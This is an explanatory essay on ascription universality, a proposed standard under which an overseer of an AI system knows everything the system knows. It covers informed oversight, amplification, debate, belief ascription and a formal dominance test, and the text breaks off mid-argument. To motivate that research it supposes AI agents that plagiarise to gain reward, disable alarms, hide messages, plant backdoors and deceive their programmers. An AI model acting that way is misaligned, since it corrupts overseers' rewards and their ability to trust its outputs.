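# Ascription universality and the overseer that knows everything a model knows

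## The idea of an overseer that knows everything the model knows

Ascription universality is a proposed standard for overseers of AI systems. Roughly, an overseer meets it by knowing everything the supervised system knows, whichever system that is. The idea comes from *Towards formalizing universality*, a January 2019 post by Paul Christiano, who was then working at OpenAI on AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want of them. The overseer could be a human with a thousand AI assistants, or a human who judges a debate between two AI systems. Christiano wanted such a standard because many AI systems learn from somebody's judgment of their work, and a judge who lacks a crucial fact will teach them the wrong thing.

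### When the judge misses something

Developers rely on judgment because most useful tasks come with no automatic score. No simple program can check whether a financial report is honest, for example, the way one can check who won a chess game. OpenAI describes the usual substitute as having a human either demonstrate the task or judge the AI's attempt at it. Neither approach works for tasks that no human can do or judge. OpenAI's examples are designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network.

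When a human judges the system's behavior, the training method is typically reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, the judge gives rewards, and behavior that earned a high reward becomes more likely. Suppose an overseer uses this method to train an agent to write original stories. The agent, which has learned from many books, takes a plot from an obscure novel and changes the names. The overseer doesn't know the novel and can't search every book in existence, so the story gets a high reward. Copying from books the overseer hasn't read earns higher rewards than writing original stories, so the agent does more of it.

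The overseer in this example may well write and reason better than the agent, but it lacks one fact that the agent knows because it did the copying. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem, which is how to reward an agent correctly when it may know things its overseer does not.

Plagiarism is a mild case. A more serious one is an agent that protects a computer system and gets a high reward from its overseer whenever no attack seems to have happened. The agent can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the alarms. Watching everything the agent does is of limited help, because a stream of bits crossing a network interface means almost nothing to an observer who can't interpret it.

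Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives a more formal version. An overseer cares about some quantity U and gives the agent a reward B(y) for its output y. If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, meaning that the agent can't predict how the reward will differ from the true value, then an agent that tries to maximize the reward is also doing its best to maximize U. But the agent may have thoughts while producing y that the overseer never has, and then B(y) is no longer efficient, even if the overseer is smarter.

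In two of the entry's examples, intelligence does little to help the overseer judge the agent's work. In one, the agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in only part of its grid. The overseer wants partial grids that extend to a full solution. It can solve the puzzle too, but its own solutions mostly disagree with the agent's fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment can be completed. In the other, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. It can't detect hidden messages, so it has to give every picture the same mark, and the agent gains nothing by leaving them out.

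A comment on the Arbital entry draws a distinction between these cases that I think matters for everything that follows.

The Sudoku agent can show the rest of its grid, and the overseer can easily reward it for doing so. But for the cat pictures, extracting a hidden message proves that a picture is bad, while no short proof can show that a picture is clean. Similarly, the source book proves that a story was plagiarized, but no document of reasonable length can prove that a story has no source. So the overseer needs a way to get the evidence against an output, which the agent has no reason to volunteer.

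Christiano argues against giving a low mark to everything the overseer can't fully understand. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an overseer that rejects them all produces a weaker system than a less careful developer would build. If the overseer instead accepts a good track record as justification, the original problem returns, because the agent may know that the record only looked good. Letting the overseer read the agent's thought process is more promising, but as the Arbital entry notes, the overseer then has to understand something about how the agent's mind works.

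### Ways to build a stronger judge

Before Christiano wrote about ascription universality, he and other researchers had proposed ways to make a judge more capable than any unaided human.

Iterated amplification starts with a human and a weak model. The human takes a question that is too hard for either alone, splits it into subquestions, gives those to copies of the model, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. This team is slow, but it should do better than the model alone. Developers then train a new model to imitate the team, or to produce answers that the team rates highly, and copies of the new model assist the human in the next round. If each round of teamwork adds more capability than the training step loses, the model and its overseer improve together.

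HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealized limit of that process. A human receives a question and may put subquestions to other humans, each of whom may do the same, and so on down an enormous tree. If the question is whether a story is original, the human at the top might request a list of its most distinctive scenes and then ask, for each book ever published, whether those scenes occur in it. A large enough tree could check every book. Nobody could hire enough people to run HCH, but it is useful because it gives researchers a fixed object to reason about, without the accidents of any particular training run.

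In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, who picks the winner. If one debater claims that a story was copied from an obscure novel, it has a strong incentive to name the book and page, so the judge can check the passage without having to find it. This helps expose evidence against an output, but only if the opposing debater can state that evidence. It may not be able to, because a model can learn an ability from subtle regularities across a huge number of training examples without having any specific evidence to cite.

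Developers still pursue this general strategy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes "amplified oversight" among the safety measures that Google DeepMind could apply to a model.

### An overseer that grows with the computation

None of these proposals guarantees that the stronger judge is strong enough. *Towards formalizing universality* opens with this worry. Sufficiently large teams of humans may be able to carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or some kinds of reasoning may work perfectly well even though humans fundamentally can't understand them. In the second case, there would be a limit to what amplification and debate could achieve.

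Christiano writes C for the computation that needs supervision, which may be a trained model, an ordinary program, or the entire process that trains a model. He writes A for the overseer, which he treats as a question-answering system, so we find out what A believes by asking it. A[C] is the overseer matched to C, with resources that depend on C. Informally, A is universal if, for every C, A[C] knows everything that C knows.

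An overseer can be more capable than C in general and still fail to be universal if C knows one thing that the overseer doesn't. In the plagiarism case, the agent knows which book it copied, so a universal overseer knows too and can withhold the reward. Christiano gave another example in reply to a reader. Suppose C proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take control. If C is in a position to know that the backdoor will work, A[C] should know about it too.

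It is imprecise to say that a computation "knows" something, since most computations don't answer questions about themselves and some might answer dishonestly. Christiano's definition therefore covers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C (hence "ascription"), and it compares two sets of beliefs by which one we would trust. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, interprets the result as a formal account of honesty. His reply to Christiano, *Nuances with ascription universality*, describes a system as universal if its explicit beliefs contain just as much information, from our perspective, as beliefs ascribed to it in any other way.

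The overseer is written A[C] because it has to grow with the computation C that it oversees. Computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs, so no fixed overseer could know everything that every computation knows. However large an overseer is, someone can write a program that computes for a thousand times longer than the overseer can. If the program spends that time on something worthwhile, such as factoring a number far too large for the overseer to factor, it ends up knowing a fact that the overseer doesn't.

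The overseer's compute can't grow too quickly, though, because an overseer that needed a million times as much compute as the model would be impractical. Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, and he compares this with the universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any other Turing machine with only a modest slowdown. More specifically, he wants an HCH tree with perfect optimization and a budget of kn to be better informed than the same kind of tree with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. A constant factor is practical if k is small, because the overseer doesn't have to judge every run. If one judgment takes ten times as much compute as one run of the model, and the overseer judges one run in a hundred, oversight adds 10% to the compute needed to run the model.

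Christiano lets A[C] depend on C in two ways. In the idealized version, only the complexity of C matters, so a more complex computation might need a longer debate, and two computations of equal complexity get the same overseer. The practical version also uses C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, for instance, the debaters might share the network's weights and its activations throughout training. For the story-writing agent, this would give the opposing debater access to whatever trace the obscure novel left in the agent. This is a much more plausible way to catch the copying than searching every library, but it works only if the debater can make sense of the trace. Christiano doesn't expect any practical version to succeed unless its idealized counterpart would.

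### Where the idea and the word came from

Christiano set out the underlying problem in 2016, in two posts called "The informed oversight problem" and "Adequate oversight". It quickly reached a wider audience when Taylor et al. (2016) made informed oversight one of the eight research topics in their agenda for aligning machine learning systems.

Christiano used "universality" in a different sense in "Universality and security amplification", which predates the 2019 definition. He worried that a clever enough message might persuade a well-meaning human to commit sabotage, and that ten copies of that human would all be persuaded too. His plan was to break every question into pieces too simple to carry such an attack, which would leave an overseer who can respond only to something like the billion most common queries. He called this overseer universal if enough copies of it, working together,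 could become arbitrarily smart rather than getting stuck. Even then, the group would lack the knowledge or expertise to solve some problems, including ones that individual humans can solve. Translation from French, for example, gets worse when nobody may look at a whole sentence. The 2019 sense is stricter because it compares the overseer with a particular computation and limits how many more resources the overseer may use.

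Both senses differ from the one in computer science, despite the comparison with Turing machines. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can, given a description of that machine. The physicist David Deutsch uses the word more broadly in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), for systems whose repertoire jumps from a few tasks to everything in their domain, such as Charles Babbage's design for a programmable mechanical computer. Turing's and Deutsch's notions are about what a system can do, while ascription universality requires an overseer to know what a computation knows. A clerk with enough paper could work through the story-writing agent's arithmetic line by line and produce the copied story without knowing that it was a copy, and so would fall short of ascription universality.

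The 2019 work consists of five posts by Christiano, which build on one another:

- "Towards formalizing universality" contains the definition, candidate overseers, and a discussion of computations that an overseer might struggle to match.
- "Informed oversight" returns to the problem of 2016, with the argument that a universal overseer could give an agent the right incentives.
- "Worst-case guarantees" is about keeping a trained model from ever behaving unacceptably, including in situations that never came up in training.
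- "Universality and model-based RL" extends the idea to systems that plan with a learned model of the world.
- "Universality and consequentialism within HCH" deals with the possibility that something hostile could arise inside the tree of humans itself, and with how HCH might detect it.

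## What it means for a computation to believe something

We need a way to determine what an overseer A and a computation C each believe before we can compare their beliefs. Christiano accepts whatever answers A gives as its beliefs, and he allows every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. He calls the latter rule the most informal step in his definition, and readers have objected to it for several reasons.

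### Taking the overseer at its word

The rule for the overseer starts from a fixed language, such as English with phrases of any length. Suppose we ask A whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13). If it answers that there probably are but it's hard to be sure, that is what A believes about twin primes.

This would be a poor account of belief in general. It would miss what a person who speaks only Spanish knows, and it would get a liar's beliefs wrong. It suits an overseer because an overseer's knowledge helps us only if the overseer can convey it. If A recognized the obscure novel behind the plagiarized story but had no way to tell us, the story would still get its high reward. So we treat A as not knowing whatever it can't convey. *Towards formalizing universality* makes an allowance for beliefs that the language can't express. If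 they have consequences that it can express, we may infer something about them from A's other answers.

The same rule would be far too lenient if applied to C, because a system that hides a belief still has it, as Rohin Shah pointed out in a January 2020 issue of his Alignment Newsletter. Christiano is therefore as generous as he can be in ascribing beliefs to C. This makes the requirement on A stricter, because the overseer has to match every set of beliefs that he allows for C.

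### Four ways to read beliefs off a program

The first procedure resembles the rule for the overseer. We ask C questions in some encoding and assume its answers reflect its beliefs. We can use those answers directly or ask what beliefs about hidden facts would explain them. For example, a weather program might predict that barometers across a region will fall and that the wind will pick up. It may have no word for a storm, but a belief that a storm is coming would explain both predictions.

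In the second procedure, we assume that C is trying to achieve something and infer what it must believe for its choices to make sense. Christiano's example is a chess program. We show it a board, see which move it makes, and assume that it is trying to win. We might conclude that it expects black to win a particular line of play, or that it believes a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one turn's worth of progress). If we assume instead that the program is trying to look like a human player, we can infer from the same moves what it believes a human would do. Christiano wants the overseer to compete with the beliefs we ascribe under both assumptions.

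The third procedure is based on how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose C returns 1 when given 113327, but would have returned 0 if 113327 had been composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. Then we can say that C knows that 113327 is prime. A program that always returns 1 knows nothing about the number, because its output doesn't depend on whether the number is prime. The procedure also covers uncertain beliefs. A program that only checks for small factors would probably have returned 0 if 113327 had been composite, so it knows that 113327 is probably prime.

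113327 is necessarily prime, so asking what a program would have done if it were composite means asking about a logical counterfactual, and Christiano isn't sure that idea can be made precise. One could instead look at what the program does with other numbers of similar size, some of which are composite. This avoids the logical counterfactual, but it gives the wrong result for a program that tests every number properly except 113327, for which its author hard-coded a 1.

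The fourth procedure applies the others to C under particular conditions, or to a part of C. If a system answers questions differently in Spanish and English, we can ascribe two sets of beliefs to it. If one part of a program arranges data in memory for quick access, we can ascribe beliefs to that part about how the rest of the program will use the data. This procedure matters a lot for safety because a system that gives harmless answers may contain a part that is working on something else. In the story-writing agent, the part that swaps the characters' names could reveal the copying even if the agent calls the story original when asked.

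These procedures are hypothetical and serve only to define the standard the overseer must meet. Christiano doesn't claim that any of them reveals what C "really" believes. He thinks different procedures would ascribe different beliefs even to a particular human, and his definition doesn't require choosing between them.

### Who does the hard work

The word "reasonable" has to rule out some ascriptions, because with enough ingenuity one can read any belief into any program. Christiano requires that the ascription itself not do the "hard work". He does not formalize this requirement, and relies on the procedures above as examples of what he would allow.

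The Alignment Newsletter illustrates the test with an agent that always says "Yes". If we ask it whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it correctly says yes. But it would be unreasonable to say the agent believes the theorem, because it would also say yes if we asked whether the theorem is false.

So a procedure can be reasonable for one program but not for another. Asking questions works well for a system that answers carefully, but it wrongly ascribes belief in the theorem to the yes-agent. The third procedure correctly ascribes no such belief, because the agent's output doesn't depend on the theorem.

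However, even if we credited the yes-agent with believing everything it says, contradictions included, the overseer's task would be no harder, because we still wouldn't trust the agent over a competent overseer. The newsletter makes a similar point about two agents, one that believes P = NP and one that believes P ≠ NP. (P versus NP is the problem of whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve.) One of the agents must be right, but neither has a good reason for its belief, so an overseer doesn't need to worry about either.

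Ascriptions are dangerous when the person making them already knows the answers. Suppose we collect a thousand mathematical statements, work out which are true, and credit the yes-agent only with its answers about the true ones. These beliefs are all correct, and anyone who knows how we compiled the list has good reason to trust them. An overseer would have to do all of that mathematics to match these beliefs, even though the agent contributed nothing. We need the "hard work" test to rule out such cases.

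### Beliefs depend on what we assume about goals

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in a comment on Christiano's post that the whole approach amounts to deducing an agent's beliefs from its outputs. In 2018, he and Sören Mindermann had published "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", which showed that an agent's behavior doesn't reveal what it wants unless we make assumptions about how rational it is. He thought inferring beliefs had the same problem.

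Suppose a chess player leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. She may want to win and have overlooked the capture, or she may want to lose and have seen it. We can't tell which by watching more of her games, because we can explain any record of play by supposing that she wants exactly the moves she makes and plans perfectly. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest ones.

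Armstrong concluded that we have to specify the irrationality ourselves, so we are "prescribing beliefs" rather than ascribing them. He saw the Spanish speaker and the dishonest answerer as two examples of a much more general problem.

I think this is a strong objection to any attempt to find the one correct set of beliefs, but Christiano isn't attempting that. The overseer has to do well against both readings of the lost queen. It needs to know whether the opponent can take the queen, which it can know without deciding what the player wanted.

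Armstrong's point still applies to the word "reasonable". Somebody has to decide which assumptions about goals and rationality a procedure may make, because the behavior of C doesn't determine the answer. If they leave out the reading in which the player wants to lose, for example, an overseer can meet the standard without knowing what a saboteur would have known.

### Adding programs, rocks and go-karts

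Other readers wondered whether simple programs have beliefs at all. One asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, and whether a program that converts GIF images to JPEG has a belief about which format is better.

Christiano answered that he doesn't assume there is any fact of the matter about what a computation believes. We can say that the adding program has beliefs about addition, about which operations will please God, or about which triples of numbers are beautiful. None of this makes the program harder to dominate, where dominating a program roughly means being better informed than it is. He wrote that the only thing that makes a computation hard to dominate is its ability to do actual work that causes its beliefs to be accurate. The same discussion mentions another very simple program, a theorem prover that searches for proofs at random.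 If it finds a proof of an unsolved conjecture, the overseer has to know that the conjecture is true in order to dominate it.

Philosophers have raised a similar worry about computation in general. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. For example, a program might alternate between two states, X and Y, for six steps, while a rock warming in the sun passes through six slightly different physical states. If we label the rock's first, third and fifth states "X" and the others "Y", then on this view the rock has run the program. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure.

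David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that to run a program, an object must do more than pass through a matching series of states once. It must be able to go through the right states from different starting points and with different inputs, and separate parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the object. Rocks don't meet these conditions. But the conditions concern which programs an object runs, and C is already a program. Even when a program really adds numbers, its outputs can be interpreted as claims about anything.

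When interpretations are as free as Putnam's, Christiano's answer handles the arbitrary ones, but the "hard work" test is still needed to exclude the informed ones. Suppose somebody reads the factors of an enormous number off a rock. If they chose the labels at random, the result is almost certainly wrong and nobody has a reason to trust it. But if they factored the number first and chose labels to match, the result is trustworthy, and the overseer is in the same position as with the list of a thousand theorems.

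The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a way to make this kind of test more precise. In "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity" (2011), he discusses the claim that a waterfall plays chess under a suitable interpretation. He conjectures that any chess program that consults the waterfall could be replaced by one that doesn't, with little extra computation, in which case the waterfall contributes nothing. We could similarly ask how much harder it would be to arrive at the beliefs we ascribe to C without using C. Consulting a rock would not make it any easier to factor a number. But if C has factored the number and reports the factors in Spanish, translating them is far easier than factoring the number again, so it is reasonable to say that C knows the factors.

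This works well for mathematics, but I don't think it works for facts about the world, because an object can contain evidence that isn't available anywhere else. Flint (2021) gives an example in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on finding a physical definition of knowledge. A computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an object and stores its location. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's case and leaves microscopic traces there. In principle, one could recover the object's position from the case, and without the case or the computer, one might have no way to recover it. Yet nobody would say that the case knows where the object is.

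Alex Flint's series considers several definitions and finds a counterexample to each. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* gives the one closest to Christiano's third procedure. In its example, a computer-driven go-kart sees a right turn ahead and plans for it. Just as it enters the turn, we freeze the world and replace the right turn with a left one. The go-kart now drives worse than if it had been approaching a left turn from the start, and by this definition, the loss of performance measures how much it had learned about the right turn. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then makes a small correction. It does equally well whether or not we swap the turns, so by the same definition it had learned nothing.

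We can then give the simpler go-kart sensors and a hard drive that records everything they detect. The drive may contain more information about the track than the planning go-kart ever had, but the recordings don't affect the driving, so by this definition the go-kart still knows nothing. That matches Flint's intuition, but he can't accept what the definition implies about a ship that makes an accurate map of a coastline and then sinks before anybody uses the map. Because no action ever depended on the map, the definition implies that there was no knowledge on board, which seems wrong.

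The ship is less of a problem for Christiano than for Flint, because Christiano doesn't need a single definition. If one procedure misses the map, another can find it, and the overseer has to match both. The go-kart with the hard drive is more difficult, because a sufficiently good analyst could infer a huge number of facts from its recordings, perhaps including which spectators are ill. If the overseer has to know all these facts, it has to do the analyst's work, even though C only stored a file. It seems more sensible to require the overseer to know a conclusion once C has drawn it, but there is no sharp line between storing evidence and drawing conclusions from it. Christiano acknowledges this when he discusses a physics simulation detailed enough to contain people.

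### The lookup table

The recordings are evidence that nobody has thought about. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger raised the reverse case, in which somebody has done a lot of thinking and C contains only the results. His post draws partly on points that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski made at an AI safety workshop.

Hubinger starts with an AI system that is trying to deceive its programmers. Its internal reasoning conflicts with its stated beliefs, so the programmers could learn something from beliefs ascribed to that reasoning that they couldn't learn from the system's answers. The system is therefore not honest in the sense he wants. He then considers a lookup table that stores the output the system would have produced for every possible input. The table takes exactly the same deceptive actions, but it does no reasoning that could be examined for hidden beliefs.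 Anyone who ascribes beliefs only by examining a system's internal reasoning might therefore conclude that the table is safe.

No realistic AI system is a giant lookup table, but Hubinger worries that much of the optimization behind a model's behavior happens during training, where an examination of the finished model would miss it. Training could fill a model with unsafe responses, making it unsafe even if it does no planning of its own. He thinks this could realistically happen through distillation, in which developers train a model to reproduce the behavior of a more powerful system. Iterated amplification relies on distillation in every round.

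Hubinger's remedy is to ascribe beliefs to a system partly on the basis of the beliefs of whatever helped create it. This requirement is easy to add to a definition but could be hard to satisfy in practice, because researchers might need to make a network's training process transparent as well as everything inside the finished network.

Christiano replied that the table itself is easy to dominate, and that for this purpose we can ignore any malicious thinking that went into designing it. He wrote that we should be interested in the training process that produced the table, which can be hard to dominate. The Alignment Newsletter likewise concludes that the overseer must be universal with respect to the entire training process, not just the final agent.

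I find this reply convincing. If we found the table on a disk and didn't know where it came from, we would have no particular reason to trust its entries. If we then learned that a brilliant schemer had compiled it, we would expect the entries to serve the schemer's purposes, but only because of what we now knew about the schemer. The thinking happened in the process that made the table, so that process has to be part of C.

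But this makes the overseer's task much larger. Suppose training a model takes a million times as much compute as running it once. An overseer with twice the resources of C would then need two million times the compute of a single run, rather than twice. Developers could hardly use that much compute for each judgment. They would have to spread it over all of training, which fits Christiano's suggestion to train the debaters jointly with C.

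### Two definitions under one name

Hubinger's post also changed the definition, perhaps without meaning to. Christiano's version compares an overseer with a different computation, whereas Hubinger's compares a single system's stated beliefs with any others we could ascribe to it. Christiano noticed the difference and said that Hubinger's version was probably better in the long run, although a little harder to use in his own arguments. He also said that Geoffrey Irving, a colleague at OpenAI who worked on debate, had been calling a similar property "belief closure". The name presumably comes from mathematics, where a set is closed under an operation if the operation never takes you outside the set. Here, ascribing beliefs to the system in some other way never adds anything to its stated beliefs.

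In October 2019, a reader of both posts asked on the forum why one system's honesty should have anything to do with one system's knowledge relative to another's (*What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*). The reader's counterexample was a streetlight that switches itself on when it gets dark. The obvious reading of its beliefs is that when the lamp is lit, it believes it is dark outside. No other reading tells us more, so the streetlight seems to satisfy Hubinger's definition, even though it would be hopeless as an overseer.

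The two definitions connect if the overseer contains the computation it oversees. Suppose an overseer satisfies Hubinger's definition and runs C as one of its steps. Christiano's fourth procedure lets us ascribe beliefs to any part of a computation, so any beliefs we can ascribe to C are also beliefs we can ascribe to a part of the overseer. By Hubinger's definition, the overseer's stated beliefs must be at least as informative as those. The streetlight also satisfies Hubinger's definition, but it contains almost no other computations, so this argument covers almost nothing it might oversee. An HCH tree with a budget of kn, however, can contain a tree with a budget of n.

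The reader who asked the question guessed instead that Hubinger's definition describes the computation being overseen. If C stated all its beliefs, an overseer could learn everything C believes just by understanding those statements. That would make oversight much easier, but developers would first have to train C to state all its beliefs, which would require an overseer that can detect when C leaves one out.

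## When one set of beliefs is better informed than another

Once we have ascribed beliefs to an overseer and to a computation, we still have to compare them. Christiano represents a set of beliefs as an infinite table that lists the expected value of every quantity we might ask about. For yes-or-no questions, we count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so the expected value is the probability of "yes". He writes 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for the two tables being compared. In what follows, 𝔼¹ belongs to the overseer and 𝔼² to a model that it oversees.

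### Why accuracy is the wrong test

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says it is "totally unachievable" for the overseer's estimate of every quantity to be closer to the truth than the model's, so he rejects this as a definition of being better informed.

Suppose we toss three fair coins and record the results as bits a, b and d. Let X be 1 if at least two of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The model sees only a. If a is 1, then X is 1 unless b and d are both 0, so the model's estimate of X is 3/4. If a is 0, its estimate is 1/4. The overseer sees a and b. If a and b are equal, it knows X for certain. If they differ, X equals d, so its estimate is 1/2.

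The overseer knows everything the model knows, and also knows b, but its estimate can still be worse. Suppose a is 1, b is 0 and d is 1. Then X is 1, and the model's estimate of 3/4 is closer than the overseer's 1/2. Learning that b is 0 moved the overseer's estimate further from the truth. This happens in two of the eight combinations of bits. An overseer with beliefs about millions of quantities will almost certainly be less accurate than the model on some of them.

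The overseer does better on average, with a mean squared error of 1/8 compared with the model's 3/16. But average accuracy can't be the definition either, because an overseer that saw only b would have an error of 3/16, the same as the model's, and would lack the one fact that the model knows. Taking an average also requires probabilities for the bits, so we are already judging the two tables from some standpoint. Christiano's definition makes this standpoint explicit.

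### The dominance formula

He writes 𝔼, without a number, for the expectations of whoever is comparing the two tables. We can think of them as our own. From this standpoint, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ.

A quantity is bounded if it stays between two fixed limits. Φ is a statement about the two tables, such as "the model's estimate of X is above 0.7", and the vertical bar means "given that". So the left side is what we expect X to be once we learn that Φ is true. On the right, 𝔼¹[X] is the overseer's estimate of X. We may not know this estimate, so the right side is what we expect it to be once we learn that Φ is true. If the two sides are always equal, nothing we could learn about the two tables would give us a reason to adjust the overseer's estimate up or down.

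In the example, we know which bits each party sees but not their values. Suppose we learn that the model's estimate is 3/4 and the overseer's is 1/2. Then a is 1 and b is 0, so X depends on d and we expect it to be 1/2, as the overseer does. If we learn only that the model's estimate is 3/4, we know that a is 1, and we also expect X to be 3/4. The overseer's estimate is then equally likely to be 1 or 1/2, so we expect it to be 3/4 on average, which again equals our expectation of X.

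Now suppose the overseer sees only b. If b is 1 and a is 0, its estimate is 3/4 and the model's is 1/4. When we learn both estimates, we know that X depends on d, so our expectation of X is 1/2. The left side of the formula is 1/2 and the right side is 3/4, so this overseer doesn't dominate the model. Its estimates are still accurate taken alone, since X is 1 in three quarters of the cases where it gives X a probability of 3/4. We can improve on its estimate only because the model's estimate reflects a, which the overseer doesn't see.

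A model whose beliefs are reliably wrong is just as hard to dominate as one whose beliefs are reliably right. Suppose the model is broken and estimates 1/4 when a is 1 and 3/4 when a is 0. If we know this, we can still work out a from its estimate, so the overseer still has to know a.

### Comparing sources of information

The overseer that sees a and b passes the test because of the law of iterated expectations. By this law, what we believe now is the average of what we would believe after learning each thing we might learn. Everything in the two tables depends only on a and b, so learning Φ can only narrow down the four possible pairs of values. For each remaining pair, the overseer's estimate is what we would expect X to be if we knew that pair. Averaging over the remaining pairs therefore gives the same result on both sides, for any X and Φ.

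Statisticians and economists have a well-developed theory of when one source of information is better than another, based on an ordering that David Blackwell described in the early 1950s. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states his theorem for two sources, P and Q. Every decision maker who reasons by the rules of probability does at least as well with P as with Q, whatever the decision, if and only if Q is a "garbling" of P. Q is a garbling of P if we could produce Q's signal from P's by discarding information or adding noise. For example, we can get a from the pair (a, b) by discarding b. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general version of this example, that seeing two variables is more informative than seeing one of them.

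Many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way, and *Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes the ordering as "quite demanding". Dominance is even more demanding. Suppose one observer sees a, another sees b, and both want to bet only on X. The two bits are equally good guides to X, so the observers tie in Blackwell's ordering. But neither dominates the other, as we saw when the overseer had only b. Blackwell's ordering compares how useful each source is alone, while dominance requires that the second source add nothing once we have the first.

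Cross-calibration, a concept from the evaluation of forecasts, comes closer. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 75% of the days for which she forecasts a 75% chance of rain. She is also cross-calibrated if this still holds when the days are sorted by what every forecaster predicted. For example, it should rain on 75% of the days for which she forecasts 75% and her rival forecasts 25%. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) attributes this test to Feinberg and Stewart. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) shows that for a yes-or-no event, she is cross-calibrated exactly when the probability of the event, given everyone's forecasts, equals her own forecast.

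This is the dominance formula for a single question. We could use it to test an overseer on any question that comes up often and whose answer we eventually learn. If we played the coin game a thousand times with the overseer that sees only b, we would see it fail, because X would be 1 only about half the time in the rounds with estimates of 3/4 and 1/4. But Christiano's definition also covers questions that come up only once or whose answers nobody ever checks.

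### Different conclusions from the same data

In the coin game, the overseer and the model differ only in what they have seen. Christiano was more interested in agents that draw different conclusions from the same data. Suppose the overseer and the model are given the same 600-digit number, and only the model has factored it. Blackwell's framework treats them as equally informed, because an ideal reasoner who sees a number also knows its factors. It therefore leaves out the difference that would let the model do something without the overseer noticing.

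Philosophers who study when to defer to an expert have found a similar limitation. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) discusses a common type of model in which every possible expert starts from the same probabilities and updates them on different evidence. In such a model, we can be uncertain about what evidence an expert has, but not about what she thinks that evidence supports. Dorst and colleagues note that these assumptions are wrong if, for example, the expert is the smartest person in the room.

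Christiano also considered comparing what two agents know, but wrote that he had no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief. The dominance formula avoids this problem because it refers only to estimates, so we can apply it to the factoring case. If we learn that the model has run a good factoring program and is confident that a certain prime divides the number, we will expect that prime to divide it, so the overseer must be confident of this too.

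However, this works only if 𝔼 includes uncertainty about mathematics. An ordinary probability distribution gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so it would already include the factors, and the model would add no information. Christiano's definition therefore needs a theory of uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows.

### Which properties are "nice"

Christiano says only that a nice property is roughly one that is simple to define and open in the product topology. He doesn't explain why the definition should be simple. Presumably an extremely long definition could itself contain facts, and we would then learn something from Φ that was in neither table.

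"Open" here means open in the product topology. The basic open sets restrict finitely many entries in the tables, each to an open interval, and leave every other entry free. All other open sets are unions of these. So whenever an open property holds, we can confirm it by checking finitely many entries to finitely many decimal places.

For example, "the overseer's estimate of X is between 0.4 and 0.6" is open, but "the overseer's estimate of X is exactly 1/2" is not, because no number of decimal places would confirm it. For an infinite list of quantities, "at least one estimate is above 0.9" is open because we can stop checking once we find one. "Every estimate is below 0.9" is not open, because we would have to check the whole list.

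Christiano also mentions continuity, as the least we could require to avoid paradoxes of self-reference. A continuous function that takes a pair of tables and returns 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't must be constant, so the requirement can't mean that Φ is such a function.

A continuous function that returns only 0 or 1 must return the same value for every pair of belief tables. We can gradually blend any pair into any other, and every blend along the way is also a pair of belief tables. (In topological terms, the space of belief tables is connected.) A continuous function can't jump from 0 to 1 along this path, so it returns the same value at both ends. Even "the overseer's estimate is between 0.4 and 0.6" isn't continuous, because it switches from false to true at 0.4.

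If we could use only constant functions, we could never learn anything about the tables, and the formula would reduce to 𝔼[X] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X]]. This means that we don't expect the overseer's estimates to be too high or too low on average. The overseer that sees only b would meet this condition, and so would a much worse one, the "anti-expert" that Dorst and colleagues describe in another context. In their example, we think two possibilities are equally likely, and the anti-expert always gives a probability of 80% to the false one. On average, we expect it to give each possibility 50%, as we do.

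So we should read "nice" as requiring an open property, or else give up on properties that are simply true or false. We could replace Φ with a weight w that changes continuously as the entries in the tables change. For example, w might be 0 when the model's estimate is below 0.69, rise steadily, and reach 1 at 0.71. The formula then becomes

𝔼[X · w] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] · w]

and we can think of w as a slightly blurred version of "the model's estimate is above 0.7".

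### A quantity that depends on its own estimate

Christiano warned that his definition becomes tricky when X is related to the behavior of 𝔼¹ or 𝔼². The worst case is a quantity defined so that the overseer's estimate is always wrong. Let X be 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. We can apply the dominance formula to it with three open properties:

1. Suppose we learn that the overseer's estimate is below 1/2. Then X is 1, so the left side of the formula is 1 and the right side is less than 1/2. To avoid a contradiction, we must have been certain that the estimate would not be below 1/2.
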